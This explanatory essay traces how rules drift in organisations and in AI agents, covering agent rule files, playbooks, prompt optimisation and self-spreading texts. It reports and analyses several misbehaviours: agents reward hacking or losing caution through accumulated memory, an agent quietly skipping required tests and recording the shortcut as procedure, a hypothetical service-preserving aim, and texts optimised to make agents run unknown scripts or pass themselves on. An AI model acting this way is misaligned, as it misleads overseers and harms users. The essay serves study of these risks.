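Other arrangements, each of which made some sense to the people who used it, had separated the two services. A written order barred allied aircraft from entering before fighters had checked the zone, but the helicopters were officially exempt, and nobody had told the F-15 pilots. The helicopters stayed on a different radio frequency because they lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. The order required fighter pilots to turn off anti-jamming when they talked to certain aircraft, but it did not list Black Hawks.

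Drift is only part of the explanation. An official familiar with the investigations counted more than 130 mistakes, and the lead pilot fired without waiting for the approval the rules required. Leveson and colleagues point out that no written procedure covered helicopters inside the zone, so the controllers' habit filled a gap at least as much as it departed from a rule. They reject Snook's suggestion that a broken computer terminal prevented the handover, because controllers didn't normally hand over helicopters even when they sat side by side.

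The habit persisted even though AWACS crews rotated about every 30 days. Commanders knew that training in the United States lagged behind practice in Iraq, so they put experienced staff on each new crew's first flight to explain how things were really done. On the day of the shootdown, one of these experts was taking a break in the galley and another was reading and napping.

The task force commander thought the coordination was working. He often flew as a passenger on the helicopters, and he also flew F-16s, whose pilots received the helicopter schedules. He didn't know that the head of the F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get those schedules and that the F-15 squadron had not.

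### How NASA's standard moved

Practice can also change while everyone follows the official procedure. The space shuttle's booster rockets were built in sections, with rubber O-rings that kept hot gas from escaping through the joints. The design did not allow for any damage to these rings, but gas eroded one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA handled shuttle damage before the Challenger disaster. She found that managers had largely followed the safety rules, though she had expected to find them breaking the rules to keep to the schedule. When engineers discovered damage, they formally acknowledged that the risk might have increased, examined the evidence and officially accepted the risk. The shuttle then flew. Its safe return became evidence for the next review, in which engineers compared any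 new damage with what NASA had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

A small calculation shows why the choice of baseline matters. Suppose reviewers accept damage up to 10% worse than the worst they have accepted before. After $k$ reviews that each use the full allowance, the limit is

$$T_k = 1.1^k\,T_0$$

After eight reviews the limit has more than doubled, although no reviewer approved an increase of more than 10%. If every review had measured the increase from the original limit $T_0$, the limit could never have exceeded $1.1\,T_0$.

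One of NASA's arguments for accepting the erosion was that there was a safety factor of three, because gas had eroded the rings to a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission on the accident, objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion was a clue that something was wrong.

On the evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's own managers reversed it. In Vaughan's account, the engineers were in a weak position partly because they had to argue against a standard that their own earlier reviews had helped set. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven crew members died.

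In northern Iraq, an inspector could have found much of the drift by comparing the written orders with the controllers' habits. At NASA, the same comparison would mostly have shown compliance, because NASA had recorded and approved each step of the drift in its paperwork. An inspector there would have had to compare against the original design to find it.

### When the manual is not enough

Work can also succeed because people depart from the manual. The anthropologist Julian Orr spent time with Xerox photocopier repair technicians and described them in *Talking about Machines* (1996). The company's manuals led a technician from an error code through a series of tests to a repair. They helped with faults their writers had foreseen, but some machines failed in ways the manuals did not cover or produced misleading codes.

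Technicians handled these cases by telling one another stories about earlier machines. In one case, a technician and a specialist faced a machine whose error codes made no sense. They swapped stories and ran tests for hours until they had a diagnosis, and the episode became another story to tell colleagues. The technicians passed the blocked-route test described earlier because they kept working on the problem after the manual ran out. Stopping there would have complied with the manual but left the customer with a broken copier.

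According to *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a course page on safety in hazardous work, procedures for complex systems are always incomplete, and front-line staff must sometimes deviate from them. The size of the gap between practice and procedure is therefore a poor measure of danger, and the kind of feedback people get may be a better one. A technician soon learns whether a copier works. But the controllers' habit looked safe as long as helicopters stayed near the boundary, and the controllers couldn't learn from those flights whether it was safe for a flight to Irbil.

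### How well do agents follow standing instructions?

Most studies test models on instructions that researchers supplied, and only some use agents working on long projects. The results still indicate which conditions make a model more likely to miss a rule.

Length is one reason agents depart from written instructions. Daniel Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, had 20 models write a business report that had to include specified keywords, with one instruction for each. With 500 instructions, the best model followed 68%. Models also tended to favour instructions earlier in the list. A keyword is easier to check than a rule about software design, so these figures show how performance falls with length but don't predict how often an agent would follow a particular instruction file.

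*AgentIF* (Yunjia Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more realistic instructions, taken from 50 real applications. The instructions averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. Even the best model followed every constraint in fewer than 30% of cases. An agent that usually follows each rule can still often break at least one. If it follows each of 12 rules 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it follows all 12 on only 54% of tasks. With 40 rules, the figure is 13%.

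Conflicting instructions are another source of error. In *Control Illusion*, Yilin Geng and colleagues (2025) gave six models pairs of incompatible formatting instructions, one from the system prompt, which a developer writes, and one from the user. The models should have prioritised the system prompt but didn't do so consistently. They often favoured one type of constraint over another, regardless of its source. If a rule file tells agents to write short comments in one place and thorough comments in another, they could therefore develop a stable habit that can't be explained by either instruction.

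In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Philippe Laban and colleagues (2025) compared how models performed when given a complete instruction and when given the same instruction split over several messages. Splitting the instruction lowered average performance across six kinds of task by 39%. The models often guessed at missing details early on, then relied too much on their guesses when the real details arrived. An agent that gets its rules piecemeal could likewise keep acting on a guess it made before it read the relevant rule.

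Agents can keep following an instruction through a long session. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Rauno Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in the system prompt and then put them in situations that favoured a competing one. The best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some extra software support, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. All the models drifted to some degree, and the drift was related to their growing tendency to continue patterns in the context as it got longer.

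Distance from an instruction matters in two ways that these results don't fully separate. The instruction may sit in a part of the context that the model uses less reliably, such as the middle, as in the research Du cites. Or the agent may have accumulated so many examples of its own recent behaviour that it imitates them. Moving the instruction closer would help with the first problem but would leave those examples in the context.

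All of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. The tests in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* also showed that agents don't simply ignore rule files.

### How drift enters the record

A departure from a rule can matter much more to later instances once an agent has written it down.

Suppose a rule file requires agents to run the full test suite, which takes 40 minutes, before every merge of new code into the main version. One instance is close to the end of its context, so it runs only the tests for the part it changed and finds no errors. It then writes in the progress file, "Process: run the tests for the changed part, then merge," and the next instance reads this as a procedure.

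In Pentland and Feldman's terms, the agent has turned a trace of one performance into an artifact that codifies the routine. An honest log entry would have been "I ran only some of the tests because I was short of context," but a later summary could easily shorten it to the same general instruction. Levitt and March's newcomers, who receive lessons without the history behind them, would find it just as hard to tell that running only some of the tests was an exception.

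Accepted failures can accumulate in the same way. An agent might add a failing test to a list of "known failures" so that others don't waste time on it. A second agent finds two failures on the list, adds a third and reports that the results are normal. Like NASA's reviews, the list records each accepted failure and becomes the baseline for judging the next one.

Existing code can also cause drift. Coding agents read it to learn a project's conventions, and it may contradict the rule file. An official who grants an exception can say that it sets no precedent, but a shortcut in a codebase looks like any other code unless somebody adds a comment.

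A simple model shows how much imitation can magnify small mistakes. Let $c$ be the share of code that follows a certain rule. When an agent writes new code, it takes its guidance from the rule file with probability $w$, and otherwise imitates a random piece of existing code. Even when its guide is correct, it slips with probability $e$. The share of new code that follows the rule is then

$$(1-e)\,[\,w+(1-w)\,c\,]$$

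As new code replaces old, $c$ settles where the two shares are equal:

$$c^* = \frac{(1-e)\,w}{1-(1-e)(1-w)}$$

If agents slip 10% of the time and always use the rule file, 90% of the code ends up following the rule. At the same slip rate, the share is 82% if they use the file half the time, 64% if they use it one time in five, and 31% if they use it one time in twenty. The share falls because the more agents imitate existing code, the more often they copy old mistakes.

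The model leaves out repairs and automatic checks. A check that rejects every violation, like a hook or one of Carlini's tests, would stop slips from becoming examples. The model also assumes that $w$ is constant, although an agent may be more likely to trust the file when the surrounding code is consistent. An experimenter could estimate $w$ by giving fresh instances the same rule file with codebases that follow the rule to different degrees. If the instances followed the rule more often in codebases that already did, they would be treating existing code as a guide to what is required.

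### Clean files and unwritten aims

A rule file can pass unchanged through a thousand instances while the share of instances that act on it falls. A reviewer who reads only the file could overestimate its influence, much as the task force commander overestimated how many pilots had the helicopter schedules.

The same gap can hide an aim that still affects what agents do. A reviewer might delete the line "keep this service running, whatever the task" from a rule file after earlier agents have already written a script that restarts the service, a test that fails when it is down and several comments describing an outage as an emergency. A new instance that reads the code may still conclude that the service must never stop.

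If an instance restarted the service because a test failed, that would show only that it responds to the test. If somebody removed the test and the script, and later instances looked for other ways to keep the service running, that would be better evidence of an aim.

Orr's technicians could preserve much of what they knew by talking to each other, and the AWACS crews could pass on a habit during a flight. AI instances that have ended can do neither, so their unwritten aims are those that are missing from the rule file but survive in the code, the notes, the messages, the people in charge or the model's weights.

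## What happens when agents write their own rules?

The agent in the test-suite example turned a shortcut into a procedure by accident, but other systems have agents write procedures deliberately. A playbook is a rule file that an agent extends and revises from its own experience so that later instances can use what it learned.

### How a playbook grows

Playbooks grow in a cycle. An agent attempts a task, and a reflection step extracts a lesson from the result. An editing step then adds, merges or deletes entries, and the next instance of the agent loads the revised playbook.

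*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a generator answers questions with the help of a memory and a curator rewrites that memory. The curator never sees the correct answers, so it has to judge for itself which solutions to keep.

One test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of the puzzles without a memory. When it had one, it wrote a short program early in the series that tried every combination, and the curator stored it. GPT-4o then reused the program and solved 93%, or 99% when the system also retrieved similar past puzzles. With the generator's instructions but an empty memory, it solved only 19%, so most of the gain came from the memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet only improved from 12% to 14%, because it kept doing the arithmetic by hand and never stored a general method.

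In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) divide the work among three roles. The Generator attempts the task and marks which playbook entries helped or misled it. The Reflector reads the record of the attempt, diagnoses what went wrong and states a lesson. The Curator turns the lesson into a short new entry, which ordinary software inserts. Each entry has an identifier and a count of how often it was helpful or harmful. The software can also merge near-duplicates, and it prunes a playbook that gets too long.

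These small edits protect older entries. Zhang and colleagues ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as splitting a bill between roommates. At step 60, the memory contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the curator rewrote the whole memory in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory. Suzgun and colleagues had seen a milder form of this problem, in which the curator wrote that earlier content was preserved but did not copy it out.

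The collapse is a single case, but Zhang and colleagues also tested their system with and without incremental edits. On AppWorld's normal tasks, it averaged 70.3% with the edits and 56.9% without them, while an agent with no playbook averaged 53.3%. The averages in the next table also include the harder tasks.

| Method | Average AppWorld score |
|---|---|
| No playbook | 42.4% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 51.9% |
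| Agentic Context Engineering, no head start | 56.1% |
| Agentic Context Engineering, with a playbook built on training tasks | 59.5% |

Zhang and colleagues report a 7.6-point lead over Dynamic Cheatsheet, but the lead is 4.2 points without the head start from the training tasks.

Agentic Context Engineering and Dynamic Cheatsheet both need reliable feedback. In AppWorld, an agent gets feedback by seeing whether its code ran. When agents had to label items in financial documents without being given the correct answers, the two methods scored 67.3% and 68.3%, while the model alone scored 70.7%. This resembles Levitt and March's superstitious learning, since the agents were storing lessons without knowing what had worked.

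*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) treats the three-role cycle as one of many possible ways to build a playbook, and has agents revise both the method and the text.

### One lesson, three revisions

Suppose an agent uploads 500 customer records to a mailing service and the request times out. The agent tries again with 100 records and succeeds. The first request timed out because a backup was running, which the agent couldn't see. The table follows the lesson from the agent's log through three revisions.

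| Stage | Text | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Log | "Uploading 500 records to the mailing service timed out at 14:10. 100 worked." | |
| Reflection | "The mailing service times out on large uploads. Use batches of 100." | The time, and the fact that it happened once |
| Merger with a note about a slow payment service | "Use batches of 100 when sending records to outside services." | Which service failed, and how |
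| Tidying | "Never send more than 100 records at once." | The limit to outside services |

Each revision is defensible because it makes the entry shorter or more widely useful. But the final rule also covers the company's own database, so an agent that has to move a million records there will now make 10,000 requests.

The prompts printed by Zhang and colleagues include worked examples that generalize in a similar way. In one, an agent guesses who the user's roommates are from payment descriptions and gets a total of 79 instead of 1,068. The sample entry is a rule for later agents to always use the phone's contact list and never try other clues. This is good advice in AppWorld, but a model given such examples may also write "always" and "never" where a lesson deserves less confidence. The printed prompts also let the Curator only add entries, so if a rule turns out to be too broad, the Curator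 can add an exception but can't reword the rule.

A prohibition also reduces the evidence against itself, because agents that obey the upload rule never find out that 500 records would have worked. If agents break the rule in a share $f$ of tasks, and larger uploads succeed with probability $r$, the expected number of tasks up to and including the first counterexample is

$$\frac{1}{f\,r}$$

With $f = 0.02$ and $r = 0.95$, that is about 53 tasks. Without the rule, agents that always tried the larger upload would usually succeed on the first task.

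### Who writes rule files, and who deletes from them?

People and agents edit most rule files in software projects without a fixed cycle, so these files are not playbooks in this strict sense. Zarzycki found that 17.7% of projects' rule files began in a commit with a coding agent's signature, and that 36.4% later received an edit with one. About 16% contained traces of a command that drafts a rule file automatically. These figures probably understate the agents' share, partly because some projects forbid such signatures.

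Some text also comes from outside the project. In 1.6% of cases, a framework or tool had inserted its own block of instructions. One block, from the web framework Next.js, warns the model that the software may differ from what it learned in training. Zarzycki also found the same set of behavioural guidelines for agents in 32 projects. A rule can therefore spread between groups of agents that have never shared a memory store.

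*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 rule files from 1,925 projects that use coding agents. It found that the files change in short bursts, through small additions rather than deletions. Zarzycki found that 81.8% of projects had edited their rule files after creating them, so people and agents do return to them.

This imbalance arises because whoever adds a rule can usually point to the failure it should prevent, while whoever wants to delete one has to guess what would happen without it. Most rules come without a reason, so the guess is often poor. Rules about the rule file can make deletion harder still. Zarzycki found that 52.7% of projects with rule files had rules about the files themselves, and a rule such as "never remove an entry without approval" would protect every other rule in the file, good or bad.

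Regularly deleting even a small percentage of the rules in a file would limit its growth. If a project adds three rules a week and deletes 1% of the existing ones each week, the file levels off at 300 rules. At 5% it levels off at 60, and with no deletion it keeps growing. Agents that already miss some rules in a list of 60 would probably miss many more in a list of 300.

### Do the files help?

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared files that agents had drafted with files that developers had committed to their projects. The study tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 tasks from 12 less familiar ones. Only the less familiar projects had files from developers. Each agent attempted each task once in every condition. In the table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the file had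 no effect.

| Source of the file | Projects | Change in success rate | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Popular | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| Agent | Less familiar | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Developers | Less familiar | +2.4% | 0.21 | At most +19% |

Neither the developers' files nor the agents' own made a statistically significant difference compared with no file, but the developers' files did significantly better than the agents' (p = 0.038). Using a stronger model to write the files didn't reliably help. Smaller models did slightly better with those files on the popular projects and slightly worse on the others.

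The files did change how agents worked. With a file present, agents ran more tests, searched more of the code and used the recommended tools. They used one package manager 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. But descriptions of the project's layout did not help them find the relevant code sooner. One model spent extra steps looking for the rule file and rereading it, although the file's text was already in the context.

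*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* compared agents with no rule file, agents with the full file in every session and agents that could open pages on particular topics as needed. It attributed most failures to a lack of coding skill, which information about the project could not fix. It also cites a study by Lulla and colleagues in which rule files reduced running time and the amount of text agents produced, so the effect on cost is still in dispute.

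These weak results are compatible with the large gains from Agentic Context Engineering. An agent that drafts a rule file for a new project mostly summarizes code that later agents can read, whereas an AppWorld playbook records what earlier agents learned from their mistakes. AppWorld's tasks also resemble one another, and Suzgun and colleagues found that a shared memory helps most when tasks have a similar structure. However, AppWorld agents with a playbook processed about 113% more input text than agents without one. Reusing previously processed text can reduce the cost.

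### When experience changes conduct

Accumulated notes can affect what an agent is willing to do as well as how well it does it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) uses the term "misevolution" for cases in which an agent that improves itself becomes less safe. In one experiment, a coding agent took a safety test, RedCode-Gen, before and after it had built up experience. It was less safe the second time, when its context included strategies it had drawn from that experience.

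Other tests in the paper used a memory of past successes and failures. In some of these, the experimenters wrote the memories by hand and then gave the agent a new request. This separates the effect of reading a memory from the process that produces it. A language model and a human judge assessed whether the agent's response was safe. Some agents relied on simple shortcuts that had accompanied past success, which the paper calls reward hacking during deployment.

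The change can be sudden. In one experiment, the agent's safety stayed stable until round 60, then collapsed. The paper concludes that a specific incident in an agent's experience can trigger the change, unlike the cumulative decline it reports in retrained models. If so, a safety check after 50 good rounds would provide little assurance about the next 50.

A long context might make an agent less careful whatever it contains. To test whether the content of the notes also has an effect, an experimenter could compare agents given these notes with agents given unrelated notes of the same length. Rule files in ordinary projects do little to counteract a loss of caution, since Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found security instructions in only 14.8% of them.

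Agents also copy their predecessors' mistakes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) studied agents that store completed runs and retrieve similar ones as examples. The agents tended to follow the retrieved examples, so an error in a stored run could spread to similar tasks later. Some records were similar to the new task but poor examples for it. The paper proposes deleting records that agents have rarely retrieved recently, to remove redundant ones, and records that have been of little use, to remove low-quality or outdated ones.

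Deleting a faulty rule may not stop an agent from writing it again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle they call error reproduction, in which an agent draws a wrong lesson from its experience, acts on it, and then draws the same lesson again from the record of those actions. In the upload example, an engineer might delete the 100-record rule, but the logs would still show hundreds of successful uploads, all of 100 records or fewer. An agent that read those logs during a reflection step could easily write the same rule again.

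To address this, Wang and colleagues keep only the records of what agents did and how it turned out, and work out fresh guidance for each task. Across several benchmarks, this design had a higher overall success rate than the other memory designs they tested, and the lowest average cost in model calls. It weakens the cycle but may not end it, because old records still contain behaviour that a faulty rule produced.

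Zhang and colleagues found that a playbook can still help an agent despite a fair number of bad lessons. They inserted harmful reflections while an agent was learning to label financial documents, this time with the correct answers available. Accuracy was 78.3% with no harmful reflections and 76.1% with one in every five steps. Accuracy fell below the 70.7% the model scored unaided only when every reflection was harmful.

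### Caution, error or aim?

Most of these changes are not aims. An agent that copies an old mistake is not trying to achieve anything, and would probably stop if the memory returned a better example. The upload rule is a constraint an agent can satisfy by doing nothing. An agent that writes harmful code after reading its own notes has become less cautious, but it is still doing what a user asked. To show that it had acquired a harmful aim, someone would have to observe it pursuing harm without being asked, or finding another way when its first attempt failed.

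Reward hacking comes closer to pursuing an aim. Suppose a customer-service agent's memory shows that refunds led to high ratings, and the agent starts offering refunds to people who only asked a question. The blocked-route test would switch off refunds. An agent repeating a habit would go back to answering questions, whereas one aiming at high ratings might try vouchers or flattery. The agents in *Your Agent May Misevolve* relied on an old shortcut, which is consistent with either explanation.

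Even if an agent passed this test, its aim would not be entirely emergent, because the company chose to measure ratings. This would be closer to Merton's displacement of goals, with high ratings as the new end.

Error reproduction can also make a group of agents appear to pass the repair test. Agents may restore a deleted rule because they value what it achieved, or because it left enough traces in the logs for the cycle to reproduce it, whether or not it served a purpose. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could delete both the rule and the logs of work done under it. If later agents still restored the rule, the logs could not be the reason, although the model's own defaults might be.

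### Rules that people can read

Agent-written rules have an important advantage over changes to a model's weights because people can read them. Zhang and colleagues point out that experts can remove outdated or wrong entries. If the playbook is under version control, a reviewer can also see when each line was added and undo a change. Nobody can remove a habit from a model's weights, such as splitting uploads into batches of 100, by deleting a line. A team can also test a rule by running the same tasks with and without it, as Gloaguen and colleagues did with whole files.

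These advantages depend on someone reading the files. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues scored the files' readability with a standard formula based on word and sentence length. The typical Claude Code file scored 42, which counts as difficult, while plain English scores between 60 and 70. Reviewing edits one at a time also has the weakness that Vaughan described at NASA. A reviewer could approve all three revisions of the upload rule without noticing how far the rule had moved from the original event.

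Comparing the current rule with the first log entry would reveal this, if the system had kept the log and linked the rule to it. Wang and colleagues' design keeps such records, but it works out new guidance for every task, so a person has no standing list of rules to review before the agent starts work.

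## What does selection favour in agent-written prompts?

A playbook usually has one current version, which agents edit in place. If a system keeps several versions of an instruction and copies some more often than others, selection can also change the wording. A line may then become common because people or software kept copying the text around it, even if no agent judged the line itself useful.

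Prompt optimization uses selection deliberately, through an automated search that writes variants of an instruction, scores them and keeps the best. EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder, two methods from 2023 inspired by biological evolution, used a language model to produce new prompts by altering or combining old ones. Promptbreeder also evolved the instructions the model followed when altering prompts.

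### How GEPA works

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method that learns from written feedback as well as from scores. It changes only the prompts and leaves the model's weights alone. The search begins with a pool containing one simple prompt, and with example tasks that it divides into a practice set and a validation set. It then repeats five steps:

1. Choose a parent prompt from the pool.
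2. Run it on a few practice tasks and record the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the score and any written feedback, such as an error message.
3. Show this record to a language model, which works out what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
4. Run the revised prompt on the same tasks, and discard it if its average score is no higher.
5. Otherwise, add it to the pool and score it on every validation task.

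When GEPA has used up its budget of runs, it returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation tasks. In a system with several prompts, GEPA revises one at a time. An optional "merge" step combines prompts from different lines of descent.

GEPA chooses parent prompts only from those that have the best score on at least one validation task, and it favours those that lead on more tasks. The scores in this table are invented.

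| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 6.0 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 10 | 3 | 5.0 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 4.5 |
| D | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8.0 |

A search that always revised the top scorer would choose D. GEPA would choose A half the time, B and C a quarter of the time each, and D never, because D is not the best at anything. GEPA would still return D if the search stopped here. A prompt's score can therefore be a poor predictor of how many descendants it leaves.

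GEPA's rule seems to help. On four benchmarks, Qwen3 8B, a small open model, averaged 48.8 with the starting prompts. The average rose to 54.9 when the search always revised the best prompt, to 54.0 when it worked from the best four, and to 61.3 with GEPA's rule. The search that revised only the best prompt tended to get stuck after an early improvement. March's simulated organizations had a similar problem, because their code could improve only while some members still disagreed with it.

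Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised the same model's average from 45.2 to 54.9. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, reached 48.9 and needed 24,000 runs per benchmark, compared with about 3,900 for GEPA. Reinforcement learning did better than GEPA on only one benchmark, a set of competition mathematics problems.

### How a useless line can spread

In 1970, the population geneticist George Price published an equation for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

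$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

For prompts, $z$ could be 1 if a prompt contains a certain line and 0 if it doesn't, and $w$ is the number of copies the prompt leaves. A bar means an average. The first term measures selection. It is the covariance between having the line and the number of copies, divided by the average number of copies. The second term measures any bias in the copying, since $\Delta z$ is the average difference between a prompt and its own copies.

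Suppose four prompts leave 2, 1, 1 and 0 copies. The first does best because it has good advice on retrying failed requests. It also happens to contain the line "keep this service running, whatever the task", which has no effect on the score and appears in none of the others. The average number of copies is 1, and the covariance is

$$\frac{2\times1+1\times0+1\times0+0\times0}{4} - 1\times0.25 = 0.25$$

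If the copies are exact, the line's share rises from 25% to 50% in one generation. Geneticists call this hitchhiking, because the line spreads only by being next to something useful.

Copying bias can work against this. If each copy of the first prompt has a 30% chance of losing the line, the second term is $(2\times-0.3)/4$, or −0.15, and the share rises only to 35%. A model that tidied prompts as it copied them might remove the line altogether, or add it to prompts that lacked it if the line matched the model's own habits.

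In GEPA, much of the improvement comes through the second term, because the model that revises a prompt has read about the prompt's failures and changes it deliberately, whereas biological mutation is unguided. This kind of search can improve a prompt in very few generations, but it also lets the revising model's preferences enter the text directly.

The merge step can separate a useful instruction from a hitchhiker only if the two are in different prompts within the system. Otherwise, the surest way to find a hitchhiker is to delete a suspect line and score the prompt again.

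### What the score leaves out

Selecting prompts by score favours whatever raises the score, including scoring mistakes. Some of these mistakes come from luck. Suppose 100 prompts can each solve half of all tasks of some kind, and a search tests each prompt on a random sample of 30. The top-scoring prompt will probably solve more than 70% of its sample, although it's no better than the others.

When Agrawal and colleagues tried finished prompts on new tasks, some did worse than the starting prompts. On an instruction-following test, the Qwen model scored 36.9 with the starting prompt, 38.6 after GEPA, 30.4 after the search that always revised the best prompt, and 28.2 after GEPA with merging. Agrawal and colleagues attribute merging's poor results with this model to its timing and its share of the budget. Luck on the validation tasks could also have contributed.

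They also reversed the score to search for instructions that made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. Each candidate still had to describe the task correctly and include everything needed to solve it. The winning prompt added trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. Most of the model's answers ended with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of a number. A reviewer looking for hitchhikers would probably have picked out the line about honey and considered it harmless.

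In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used selection to weaken safe behaviour more directly. They had a language model write and revise texts, and kept the ones that agents most often adopted and passed on. Some of these texts led agents to take harmful actions, such as running an install script from an unknown source. But a search for a text that would make agents give away secrets failed against one of the two main models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted even texts whose instructions were harmless.

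The researchers deliberately chose a bad target in both experiments, so neither shows how often an ordinary, useful score has the same effect by accident. This could happen if safe behaviour lowers the score. For example, a company might score its customer-service prompts by the number of requests an agent completes per hour. A prompt with an instruction to skip the identity check when a customer sounds confident would score higher, because skipping the check saves time and the score includes no penalty for it.

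Selection can also strengthen safe behaviour if the score includes it. On a benchmark that rewards agents for protecting private information when they delegate work, GEPA raised the Qwen model's score from 80.8 to 91.9. To check anything the score omits, a team would need to run a separate safety test before and after optimization, without using it in the search.

### Texts that get copied

Texts can be selected through copying without being scored. If agents or people pass some texts on more often than others, those texts become more common, whether or not they help anyone do a task. In an essay for the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, Farlow, Rush and Ceruti speculated that imitation could spread a tendency, such as seeking power, from agent to agent, and that the tendency could outlast the agent that started it. They argued for this but did not test it in an experiment.

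Papadopoulos and colleagues tested something similar with chains of agents. Each agent met the next one briefly and then lost its context, keeping only its files. The planted texts promoted a cause, such as whale welfare or one country's dominance, and asked agents to pass the message on.

Some texts spread just as well at the tenth meeting as at the first, although their original message had faded. One began by promoting American dominance but lost that aim and ended as a remark about agents' dependence on Linux. When the search also rewarded texts for keeping their message, it tended to produce texts that included a request to copy them word for word.

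The surviving texts also shared a strange style, with talk of consciousness, protocols and resonance. To test whether selection had favoured this style, Papadopoulos and colleagues had the same model write new texts without selection and compared how often each theme appeared in the two sets.

| Theme | Unselected texts | Selected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness or persistence | 96% | 99% |
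| Protocols | 85% | 93% |
| Agents as "nodes" in a network | 86% | 79% |
| Invented technical language | 36% | 45% |
| Resonance, waves and echoes | 29% | 22% |
| A coming "convergence" | 50% | 14% |

Most themes were about as common without selection, so the style came largely from the model that wrote the texts. Further tests suggested that the themes helped a little, particularly with harmful messages, but some texts spread well without them. The same comparison is useful in other cases, because a feature that many surviving texts share is evidence of selection only if it was rarer before selection.

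Agents were much less likely to pass a text on when they had other work to do, mostly because the work distracted them. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions stopped nearly all spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked at posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to start a self-spreading text, but none was very successful.

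### How faithfully do agents copy?

To spread through shared files, a belief has to survive both in the memory of an agent that has read it and in the files that agent writes later. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured both kinds of survival in simulated workplaces and households, where people's AI assistants read and wrote documents for them but had no direct contact with one another.

The study followed 1,473 assistants for up to 15 time steps, and once a belief was in an assistant's memory, the retention rate stayed at about 100%. Assistants were less reliable at repeating the belief in writing. It appeared in only 69% of new documents, with large differences between models. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeated it in 83% to 86% of their documents, while GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6 did so about half as often. The request to pass the belief on appeared in some form in 68% of documents,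 but word for word in only 55%.

We can't use these rates to predict how ordinary notes spread, because the researchers had optimized the text to spread. But the rates do show why a belief can survive unreliable copying. An agent that reliably remembers the belief can fail to pass it on many times and still succeed later. If an assistant keeps the belief and writes five documents, each with an independent 0.69 chance of repeating it, the chance that at least one does so is 99.7%. If each document's chance is only about 0.42, half the rate of the two most faithful models, the chance that at least one repeats it is still 93%.

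For the belief to spread, other assistants must also read the documents. Even if every reader adopted the belief, each assistant's documents would have to reach about 1.45 new readers on average (1/0.69) for the number of holders to grow. In these simulations, assistants usually adopted the belief after reading a document that contained it, but most documents they read did not contain it, so the spread depended heavily on which files people happened to share.

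A text can gain copies by including a request to be copied, as these did, or by stating a long-term goal that gives each agent a reason to recruit successors. An unrelated instruction can also hitchhike on a useful template that many people share, and so end up in every document made from that template.

### Personas that users carry between chatbots

Human users can also do the copying. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes chatbot personas that talk about spirals, recursion and their own awakening. Their users post the personas' writing online. In Lopez's terms, a "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out such a persona, and a "spore" is a fuller record meant to let one particular persona continue, sometimes in another company's chatbot. Lopez tried a few seeds and got the right sort of persona about half the time.

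Lopez recorded 115 cases on the discussion site Reddit and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. Cases became much more common in April 2025, shortly after OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model. They declined in August, when OpenAI retired the model, although it brought GPT-4o back within days. She calls a persona parasitic when it harms its user, for example by reinforcing false beliefs, and compares such personas with biological parasites, which need no intentions.

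People clearly copy seeds and spores, and these texts can clearly change how a chatbot behaves. The evidence that selection shaped them is weaker. Lopez relied mainly on public posts, which overrepresent people who like to post, and she had no comparison group of chatbots that had never received a seed. The similarity between personas might come from the models rather than the seeds. Some users were upset to find that strangers had published insights they had thought were their own, which suggests that the same ideas often arose independently. Two of Anthropic's Claude models also drifted towards similar spiritual themes in conversation.

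Readers of the essay raised other objections. One suggested that users were acting out of misguided altruism towards beings they believed to be conscious, which would make "parasite" the wrong word. Another pointed out that ChatGPT's training did not seem to select for personas that persuade users to spread them.

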